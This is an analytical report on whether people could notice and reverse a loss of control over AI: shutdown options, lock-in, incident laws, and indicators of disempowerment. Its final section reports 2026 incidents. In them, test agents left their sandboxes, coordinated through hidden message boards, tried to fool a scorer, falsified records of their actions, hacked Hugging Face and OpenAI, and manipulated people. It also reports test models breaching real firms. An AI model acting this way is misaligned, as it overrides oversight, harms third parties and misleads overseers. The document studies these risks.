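Switching off an AI system or taking power back from it would be harder if the system resisted or if people could not do without it. To regain control, people would have to notice that they had lost it, agree to act, have the means to act, and survive the consequences.

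### Noticing the loss

Developers test AI systems before release and monitor them afterwards. But *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that a system may behave differently in tests than in use.

The usual way to catch rare faults is to run more tests. Suppose a system does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. A thousand tests have about a 10% chance of catching it, while 30,000 tests have about a 95% chance. But if the system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even a million tests may find nothing.

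Looking inside the system would help if people understood what they saw. A large language model consists of hundreds of billions or more numbers, which training adjusts automatically. Engineers can read every number and still be unable to predict what the model will do. Researchers have linked some patterns inside models to particular concepts, but nobody can yet inspect a model and certify that it has no dangerous goal.

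The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The scale suits a system that fails openly and often, but if a system hid its failures well, the first clear sign might come at level 5.

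### Agreeing to act

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began flooding the stock market with unintended orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff were authorized to switch the software off, and nothing in the software prevented them. But they didn't understand what had gone wrong, and one attempted repair made the problem worse.

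An AI system could do its damage before people had finished discussing how to respond. They can partly avoid this delay by deciding in advance what to do. For most of the trading day, for example, American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%.

Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Thresholds are hard to set because false alarms also do harm. Stix and colleagues fear that without a clear definition, people will raise alarms over minor failures and officials will stop taking the danger seriously.

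A simple rule is to switch a system off when:

probability that people have lost control > cost of switching off ÷ harm that switching off would prevent

If an AI system could cause $1 trillion in harm and switching it off would cost $1 billion, people should switch it off when the chance of that harm is above 0.1%. If their dependence on the system raises the cost of switching it off to $200 billion, the chance has to be above 20%. So the more people depend on a system, the stronger the evidence they will want before they switch it off, and that evidence is harder to get if the system behaves well when observed.

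*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to rogue AI agents. RAND, an American research organisation, designed the scenario, which extends to control of water and power systems. Real advisers would also have to win over other countries, because a US president cannot order a data centre in China to close.

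Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, suggests that international organisations prepare crisis procedures they can use without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes. Such procedures could speed up warnings and advice, but these would not compel a government to switch off an AI system.

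### Having the means

Shutting down a widely used AI system would take more than unplugging one machine. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. The operator can still shut a model down while it controls all of them, but this would be harder if copies were running on other people's machines.

Cutting the power stops a model from running but leaves its file intact. A model of a trillion numbers can fit into about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Many developers also publish models for anyone to download, and cannot recall the copies. But a file does nothing until someone or something runs it on suitable computers. The models that AISI tested in 2025 struggled to keep copies of themselves running for long.

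Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three last resorts that the United States might use by itself against a catastrophically dangerous AI that had spread around the world. He doubts that any would be reliable:

- *Electromagnetic pulses.* Nuclear weapons exploded high above the Earth can damage electronics on the ground. Each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the field tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid did not. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.
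- *Shutting down the internet.* This could stop copies from spreading and coordinating. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a shutdown would probably be incomplete, and people would lose essential services that depend on it.
- *Using other AI.* Specialised programs could compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt down its copies. Nobody knows whether they would work against a sophisticated opponent, and they might get out of control themselves.

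Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, although he thinks they would probably be critical to any overall strategy. His pessimism therefore applies to a system that people failed to stop early. He also assumes the system can survive without human maintenance, which no AI system can do today.

### Surviving the cost

In 2017 a cyberattack disabled most of the computers at Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Staff kept about 80% of its cargo moving, largely by hand, while engineers reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. To rebuild the network, they needed a copy of the data that controlled who and what could connect to it. The only copy they found was in Ghana, on a server that a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

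Suppose a country had to switch off the AI in its hospitals, power grid and food distribution at the same time. It would need an untouched backup and people who could do the work without the usual systems, which are what saved Maersk. It might also have to manage for much longer than ten days. If the AI had been the only thing keeping the grid stable, turning it off could cause a blackout, and then water pumps and telephones would begin to fail.

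Sienicki and Sienicki treat stopping a dangerous process and recovering from a catastrophe as separate tasks, but note that both may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. An electromagnetic pulse that disabled an AI system might also destroy the equipment people would need to restore electricity.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends investing immediately in resilience against AI that people could never bring back under control, mainly by limiting what it could attack. Much of this would also help with ordinary failures. A hospital that spent one day a year working without AI would find out which tasks its staff could no longer do. The exercise would cost money and inconvenience patients, so hospitals under pressure to cut spending might skip it.

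### What AI systems still need from people

AI systems run on machines that people house, power and repair. In 2024 Meta's engineers reported that unexpected faults had interrupted the training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, but it could not replace a burnt-out processor. If every fault in a processor or its memory were permanent, about 9% of the processors would fail each year. At that rate, without replacements, half would still be working after about seven years.

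People could shut AI systems down much faster by cutting off their electricity. A data centre's backup generators typically have enough fuel for one to three days, and then somebody has to deliver more.

New chips depend on a few companies. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-speed memory that AI processors use.

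Computing power is concentrated too. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. The clusters on its list made up only 10–20% of the world total, so the true shares could differ. Even so, the two governments could probably shut down most of the world's advanced AI computing if they both wanted to. Tracking where high-end chips go would help them find the rest.

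The concentration of AI infrastructure makes a shutdown easier to carry out, but it leaves the decision to very few people. Most people cannot turn off a data centre in Texas. An AI system might need only enough engineers and power workers to keep its machines running, and it could pay them or obtain a government's protection. People therefore have the most power over AI systems when they act together.

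To stop depending on people entirely, AI systems would need machines that could run power stations, mine and refine materials, put up buildings, and make both chips and chipmaking equipment. Robots would also have to repair everything, including one another. If even one essential part or skill were missing, production would eventually stop, though a stockpile might delay this for years. If an AI system's goal were only to survive, not to grow, older chips that are easier to make might be enough.

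People could lose practical control over AI systems long before machines could do all this. A robot-run power station would remove the quickest way to stop an AI system, even if the station still needed human-made parts. People might also depend on the AI too much to cut its power. A government could switch off the grid for an hour, but if its hospitals have backup power for one day and the AI system has fuel for three, it may be unable to keep the grid off long enough to stop the system.

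### Could a set of goals last for millions of years?

Human rulers die, and their successors often have different goals. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could end this source of change, because it would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. If such an institution took power, people might never get another chance to take it back.

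Part of their argument rests on digital error correction. Suppose a set of goals fills a file of a trillion bits (ones and zeros), and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year on any one computer. Three computers each hold a copy, and once a year they compare their copies and settle disagreements by majority vote. A bit goes wrong permanently only if it flips on at least two computers in the same year:

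chance per bit each year ≈ 3 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

At that rate, a file of a trillion bits would still get about three permanent errors a year. With eleven copies, the same bit would have to flip on at least six computers in one year to cause a permanent error. The chance of any permanent error in the file over a million years would then be less than one in a quadrillion.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a software bug or a war could make all eleven fail at once. Storing the copies far apart on different kinds of computer would reduce this risk, but Finnveden and colleagues accept that a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent opposition could still interrupt an otherwise stable institution. The institution would have to be powerful enough to defeat its opponents as well as good at keeping records.

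Storing an AI institution's goals perfectly does not guarantee that they keep their meaning. Americans still have the exact words of their constitution, but judges disagree about what those words require. An AI institution would also face situations that its founders never imagined. It could keep unchanged copies of its original AI systems and have them rule on new cases, but those systems might badly misjudge a world they had no information about.

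An AI system's goals may be mixed up with everything else it has learned, rather than stored in a separate file that anyone can protect, in which case further learning might change them. Its operators could prevent this by stopping it from learning, but it might then be unable to cope with new threats. They could instead let it learn and regularly reset it to an earlier version, though they would need some way to tell useful learning from a change of goals. Error correction can restore the original bits, but it cannot show whether the system's actions still serve their original purpose after the world has changed.

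The argument is therefore much more convincing about storing goals than about pursuing them faithfully for a million years. But drift wouldn't necessarily help people regain power, because an institution could move far from its founders' goals without giving anyone else more influence. It could also do enormous harm without lasting a million years, since even two centuries is longer than anyone now alive could wait.

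### Emergency plans and legal duties

Somani and colleagues' study, which RAND published in July 2025, deals with general-purpose AI systems that escape adequate human oversight. Their recommendations, which are not binding, are that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control, track computing resources, hold regular drills and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. The researchers warn that firewalls and malware detection may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

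California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a loss of control counts as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that escaped control without hurting anyone might still be covered, because Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards as a reportable incident.

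Large developers must also publish safety frameworks, which outline how they would respond to incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Every three months they must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes. These assessments matter because a dangerous model might never go on sale. CalMatters notes that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so officials might learn of a loss of control that the public never hears about.

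California's SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut their models down. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required this for models under a developer's control, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, though companies that don't sign it must show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, including from loss of control, and keep each model below that level. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they must tell the EU's AI Office within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days if there has been a serious cybersecurity breach. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

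The AI Act itself goes further than SB 53. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models or order their recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could take a model off the European market, but it wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded or stop the model from running elsewhere.

| Plan or law | What it would cover | What it would not cover |
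|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2025 study | Advice on detecting, escalating and containing a loss of control | Any duty to follow the advice |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, published safety frameworks and assessments of risks from internal use | A required off switch |
| EU Code and AI Act | Limits on risk, incident reports and recalls from the European market | Copies already downloaded or running elsewhere |

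None of the three would do much about people losing influence through lawful automation. For example, a company that replaced all its staff with obedient AI would have no loss of control to report.

China has also begun to prepare for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The listing doesn't show that officials could contain a system that had spread abroad.

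Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US-based specialists to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measure, and found limited optimism that the measures were feasible. The specialists answered in early 2025, before California passed SB 53 and the EU finished its Code.

Reports under these laws are due in two or fifteen days. Knight Capital's software did its damage in 45 minutes, so a report on a failure that fast would come too late to stop it, but would help officials prepare for the next one. During an incident, the developer would still have to recognise it and decide whether to switch the system off.

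## What would show that control over society is shifting to AI?

A gradual shift of control to AI might never produce an incident to report, so people would have to look for other evidence. They could start with how much they use AI, but people can use it heavily without losing control, just as a surgeon relies completely on anaesthetic machines and still decides when to operate.

Three questions help to separate reliance from loss of control:

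- *Notice.* Can the people concerned tell that a result is bad, soon enough to do something about it?
- *Overrule.* Can they reject or change the result, and make the change stick?
- *Manage without.* Can they reach their goal some other way, at a cost they can bear?

These questions draw on Chin and colleagues' requirements for control. Noticing is the sensing part of a control loop, overruling is the intervention, and having another way to reach the goal adds to requisite variety, the range of responses that control requires.

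A shopkeeper who adds up her takings on a calculator is still in control of the sum. If it shows £40,000 on a day when she sold about £400 of goods, she will notice, and she can ignore the answer and do the sum on paper. This is true whether she uses the calculator twice a day or a thousand times.

An official who reviews an AI system's recommendations on disability benefits may have full legal authority to overrule it, but have 200 files to get through in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. She cannot read a long medical history in that time, so she approves the recommendations without noticing whether they are wrong. The claimant notices as soon as the money stops, but can reverse the decision only through a long appeal and may be unable to pay the rent in the meantime.

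Something similar has happened with much simpler technology. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and demanded benefit repayments that many of them did not owe. Recipients complained from the start, but the scheme ran for about four years before the government conceded in court in 2019 that such a debt was unlawful.

A trading system that nobody can pause fails in a different way. Some programs that trade on blockchains can't be stopped or altered because their developers left out any means of doing so. The owners can see their losses mounting but can't intervene. Whether they lose control of anything more important depends on the third question. A pension fund with 1% of its money in the system can write off the loss, but a country whose banks do all their bond trading through it may have no other way to borrow.

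People who fail only the third question still have control. No modern city could manage without electricity, but people notice power cuts and can tell the company to fix them. A fallback also doesn't help people who don't realise they need it. People have therefore lost control if they cannot notice bad results, or if they can neither overrule them nor manage without the system.

*Who's in Charge?* treats lost skills as less of a concern, arguing that someone who has GPS is no less empowered for having forgotten how to navigate by the stars. That seems right for a hiker but less clearly right for a navy. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. Not every sailor needs the skill, so it makes more sense to ask whether a ship could navigate without GPS than whether each person aboard could.

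Nobody can put these questions to a whole society directly. Several statistics bear on them.

### The labour share

A low labour share of income would suggest that workers had less bargaining power. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 53.8% for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues use a figure of about 60%, but it covers the whole economy, so the difference between the two figures does not reflect a recent fall.

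The record low is weak evidence about AI. Much of the decline came between 2000 and 2012, before companies had anything like today's systems, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few dominant companies. The statistic also combines income from AI with income from buildings, machines and every other source besides labor. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately.

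Wage data could fail to show a shift in control to AI. If a bank lets AI decide who gets a loan but keeps its loan officers to explain the decisions to customers, control over lending has shifted even though the bank still pays the same wages.

### Companies' use of AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

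Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because the Bureau broadened its question in late 2025. Until then it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. When it asked about AI in any part of the business, the figure jumped. The survey also doesn't distinguish a bakery whose owner asks a chatbot for recipes from an insurer that settles claims automatically.

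Data on how businesses use AI are a little more informative. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its API, which lets a company's software call Claude directly, was automation. In automated use, the user hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. The figure was about 50% on the Claude.ai website. But a company can automate a task and still check the results, so this is evidence only of delegation.

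We would learn more from what happens when AI becomes unavailable. Italy provided a small test in the spring of 2023, when its regulator's order took ChatGPT offline there. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Some probably got around the ban, since use of tools for doing so rose. Programmers also used AI far less then than they do now. A Census question about how long a business could keep going without AI would be more useful than another about whether it uses any.

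### AI's share of AI research

If AI systems did most of the design of their successors, people might understand those successors less well and find them harder to correct. Anthropic publishes the only regular measure of AI's share of this work, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It grades tasks from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3, where AI collaborates, or above, and none was at AL5.

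To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic was therefore assessing its own work and using Claude to measure Claude's contribution. If Claude overrated that contribution, the index would be too high, though Anthropic would need to explain why the same bias produced a figure below 1% in February.

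A second study gives some outside support. METR worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to readers. Some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster, but such guesses are unreliable.

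METR also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and Anthropic's own account of its workforce is consistent with this. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, the agents that Anthropic employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, but spent about 80% of each session waiting for a person to reply. People were still making decisions, which is reassuring about control, but they were also the bottleneck, which gives the company a reason to consult them less often.

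The same article reports that the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%. This may be better evidence on the third question than the index is, because a company that trains few beginners will eventually have few experts who could do the research without AI.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

A customer who can switch to another supplier can overrule the first one by leaving. On quality alone, switching looks easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and OpenAI's 1,481, with xAI and Google in between. The ratings work as they do in chess:

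chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

A lead of 22 points gives Anthropic's model a 53% chance of winning a comparison, so most users would hardly notice the change. Even DeepSeek's model, 79 points behind, would win about 39% of the time.

Actual use is much less evenly spread, at least in programming. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) traced 136 million pieces of work on public GitHub to coding agents. Three agents accounted for 91% of that work, and Anthropic's Claude Code alone for 77%. These shares are rough because each small save by one agent may count as much as a finished proposal by another, and because the data exclude private code.

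Market concentration can mislead about whether customers are able to switch suppliers. Customers in a highly concentrated market may all have picked the same product because it was slightly better, and could all leave next month. But a hospital that has built its records around one supplier gains little from having five others to choose from. Switching also doesn't help if the rivals share a weakness. All the leading models need chips from the same few factories, and Stanford HAI notes that the most capable models are now the least transparent, so a customer may not be able to tell what they have in common.

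### How often people overrule AI

How often people overrule a computer's decisions comes closest to measuring control. Nobody publishes a figure for society as a whole, but there are scattered examples. From 2014, Poland used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the digital-rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

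That might mean the clerks were rubber stamps, or that the system was usually right. If reviewers never reverse a correct decision:

share of decisions overruled = share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers catch

If reviewers overrule 1% of an AI system's decisions, the system may be wrong 1% of the time, with reviewers catching every error, or wrong 20% of the time, with reviewers catching one error in twenty. Likewise, if the overrule rate falls, the AI may be improving or the reviewers may be giving up.

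Planting errors would show whether officials check an AI's recommendations or just approve them. Airports already test screeners this way, using software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. A benefits agency could slip a hundred wrong recommendations into its officials' files and count how many they corrected. If they corrected only five, the agency would know that its human review provided little real oversight.

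Anthropic's figures for its own agents show how much review can shift from people to software. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time. An automated monitor checked their actions and blocked about 21,000 out of a billion. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. So few blocks and human reviews could mean that the agents behave well and the monitors prioritize sensibly, but human oversight depends almost entirely on whether the monitors pick the right transcripts.

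### Letting a chatbot judge

People can also give up judgement in their private lives. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of *disempowerment potential*. Anthropic gives the rates for severe cases:

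| Kind | What a severe case looks like | How common |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Borrowed values | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

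The researchers found signs of actual harm as well as potential harm. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken actions that did not fit their own values in 0.018%. In some of these, people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it. Both figures are probably too low, because users may not return to tell the chatbot what happened, such as the end of a relationship.

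The users asked AI what to do and whether they were in the wrong, and they seldom argued with the answer. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the rates. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The sample covers one company's consumers in one week. It counts conversations, not people, so the severe cases could come from many users or from a few who returned every day. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating unless that rating was "severe".

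The trend is even harder to interpret. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A change in subjects cannot fully explain the rise, because it also occurred within the riskiest subjects. But as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so troubling conversations would make up more of the rated sample even if they were no more common overall.

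### When people like the result

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. Those who regretted acting on Claude's advice rated their conversations less favorably, but those who had come to believe something false and acted on it still rated theirs well. People in this last group fail the first question of the test, and asking whether they are satisfied won't reveal it.

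A society might not notice that people were losing influence if it was growing richer at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has an outside reference point for judging whether an economy or a culture still serves people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that military commanders might not detect small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

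Suppose a council and its AI adviser agree on 95 decisions out of 100. The council would get what it wants on those 95 even if the AI decided everything, so only the five disagreements can show which of them is in charge.

Political scientists disagree about who influences policy even among humans. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions and found that ordinary citizens often got what they wanted, but had almost no influence of their own once the views of the rich and of interest groups were taken into account. Others reanalyzed the data and found that the rich and the middle class usually agreed, and that when they disagreed the rich won only slightly more often. Researchers have argued about this for years, even with decades of opinion polls to work from, so they should not expect a quick answer about AI's influence.

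AI could also remove the disagreements by changing what people want. Imagine that residents want a park on an old railway yard, while the council's AI recommends a data centre. After several years of AI-written news and advice, 80% of residents favour the data centre, and the council builds it. A survey would show that the council did what residents wanted, whether good arguments had changed their minds or the AI had worn them down.

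Developers can't count on ordinary training to prevent disempowering answers, because they often train models on what users like. *Who's in Charge?* tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

Researchers could learn more by recording what people want before an AI system advises them, and by comparing them with similar people who get no AI advice or who also hear the opposing case. Once everyone has grown up with AI advice, there will be no comparison group, so researchers who want a baseline need to collect it soon.

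### What would count as a shift

It helps to settle now which readings would count, before anyone has a reason to explain them away. The thresholds below are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Evidence for a shift | Evidence against | Present reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Falls by another five points within five years, mostly in industries that use AI heavily | Holds steady as AI spreads through those industries | Record low, but most of the fall came before modern AI |
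| Companies' use | Most firms could not get through a week without AI | Firms use it widely and get through planned outages | 22% use it, and nobody has tested the rest |
| AI-led research | AI leads most of it, some has no human involved, and staff can no longer explain the results | AI leads more, but people still choose the projects and can check the work | 26% at one company, none fully autonomous |
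| Suppliers | Large customers need years to switch | They switch within weeks when a supplier fails them | Several close rivals, but heavy concentration in visible coding |
| Overruling | Reviewers miss most planted errors | They catch nearly all, and their corrections stand | No general figures |
| Ceding judgement | Severe cases become ten times as common in comparable samples | Rates hold steady or fall as use grows | Under 1 in 1,000, perhaps rising |

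The figure for AI-led research has moved furthest towards a shift in control, and did so within six months. But it was self-reported by one company, whose staff still direct the work. The labour share and the chatbot study are weak evidence of the same shift, and both could have other explanations. The close competition among suppliers is some evidence against it.

These measurements show that people are delegating more to AI, in some places very quickly, but not that they have lost the ability to take the work back. This is only limited reassurance, because hardly anyone has run the two most direct tests of that ability, planted errors and planned outages. Several indicators moving together would be stronger evidence than any one alone. If the labour share fell while AI companies spent more on lobbying and reviewers caught fewer errors, it would be hard to attribute all three changes to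 coincidence.

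## Have AI systems already escaped human control?

Those measurements mostly concern AI that does what people ask. During 2026 several AI systems did serious things that nobody had asked for, and some people concluded that AI had already escaped human control. In July Gardels wrote in the magazine *Noema* that AI had entered what Russell calls the *loss-of-control transition*. After this transition, an AI system can achieve its objectives whatever they are, and people "no longer have a say in what happens".

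Russell's words in the article are more cautious than its headline. He says an earlier transition comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens", which suggests that the loss of control is still ahead. The earlier transition is the point when less time is left than people need to solve the control problem. Most people he talks to think that point has already passed.

By November he was also saying that AI had begun to escape control in particular cases, telling a conference that "significant loss of control events" were under way (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). The incidents of 2026 are fairly good evidence about whether people can still stop AI systems, but much weaker evidence about how much time is left.

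### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could break into software. For each task, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, the *flag*. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another.

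OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

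Many of the agents had tasks they could not do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, which made up 93% of those the agents discussed. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the flags were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

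IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to get the solutions. METR's explanation is better supported, because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI systems that often made mistakes. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions, though METR found only small cases of this.

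The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took login credentials. Hugging Face says the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. The agents also attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data.

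One agent concluded that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left without joining in. Another reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after a different agent sent it the message "GO".

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to that run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

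On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service that supplied them with software. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the service, took it offline and revoked their credentials. The managers in charge of the response did not understand the message board's significance, but rebuilding the service wiped the board too. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

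Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack, notified law enforcement and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and the company made the connection the next day. By then the agents had been on the internet for about twelve days, and Hugging Face had shut them out a week earlier. OpenAI then quickly stopped the tests that were running and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

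This failure had more to do with detection than with authority. Nobody at OpenAI needed special powers to end an evaluation. Some staff had seen the message board seven weeks earlier, but what they knew did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

### Anthropic's tests and the British trials

Anthropic had a different problem. It had told models that they were hacking simulated targets, but mistakes in the set-up had left them connected to the real internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the company disclosed three breaches, in tests dating back to April. It later disclosed a fourth. Hindustan Times describes what the models did:

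- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package, which real systems then installed. Anadolu Agency puts the number of systems at 15.
- An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to its task before it backed off.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information, after trying and failing to abort.

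Anthropic identified the breaches itself, but up to three months after they happened. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* argues that such cases are failures of infrastructure as well as of AI, because instructions cannot make up for a connection left open. This fairly describes Anthropic's tests, in which models were mostly doing what the company had asked, but to targets it had not intended. It fits OpenAI's agents less well, because they broke through existing barriers.

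Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that AISI saw agents take unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Hindustan Times, apparently describing the same study, says AISI recorded 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the models tended to manipulate people to get results. AISI was watching for this behaviour, so it did not rely on a victim to report it. Unlike a list of accidents, its result also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, but the rate applies only to the tasks and safeguards that AISI used.

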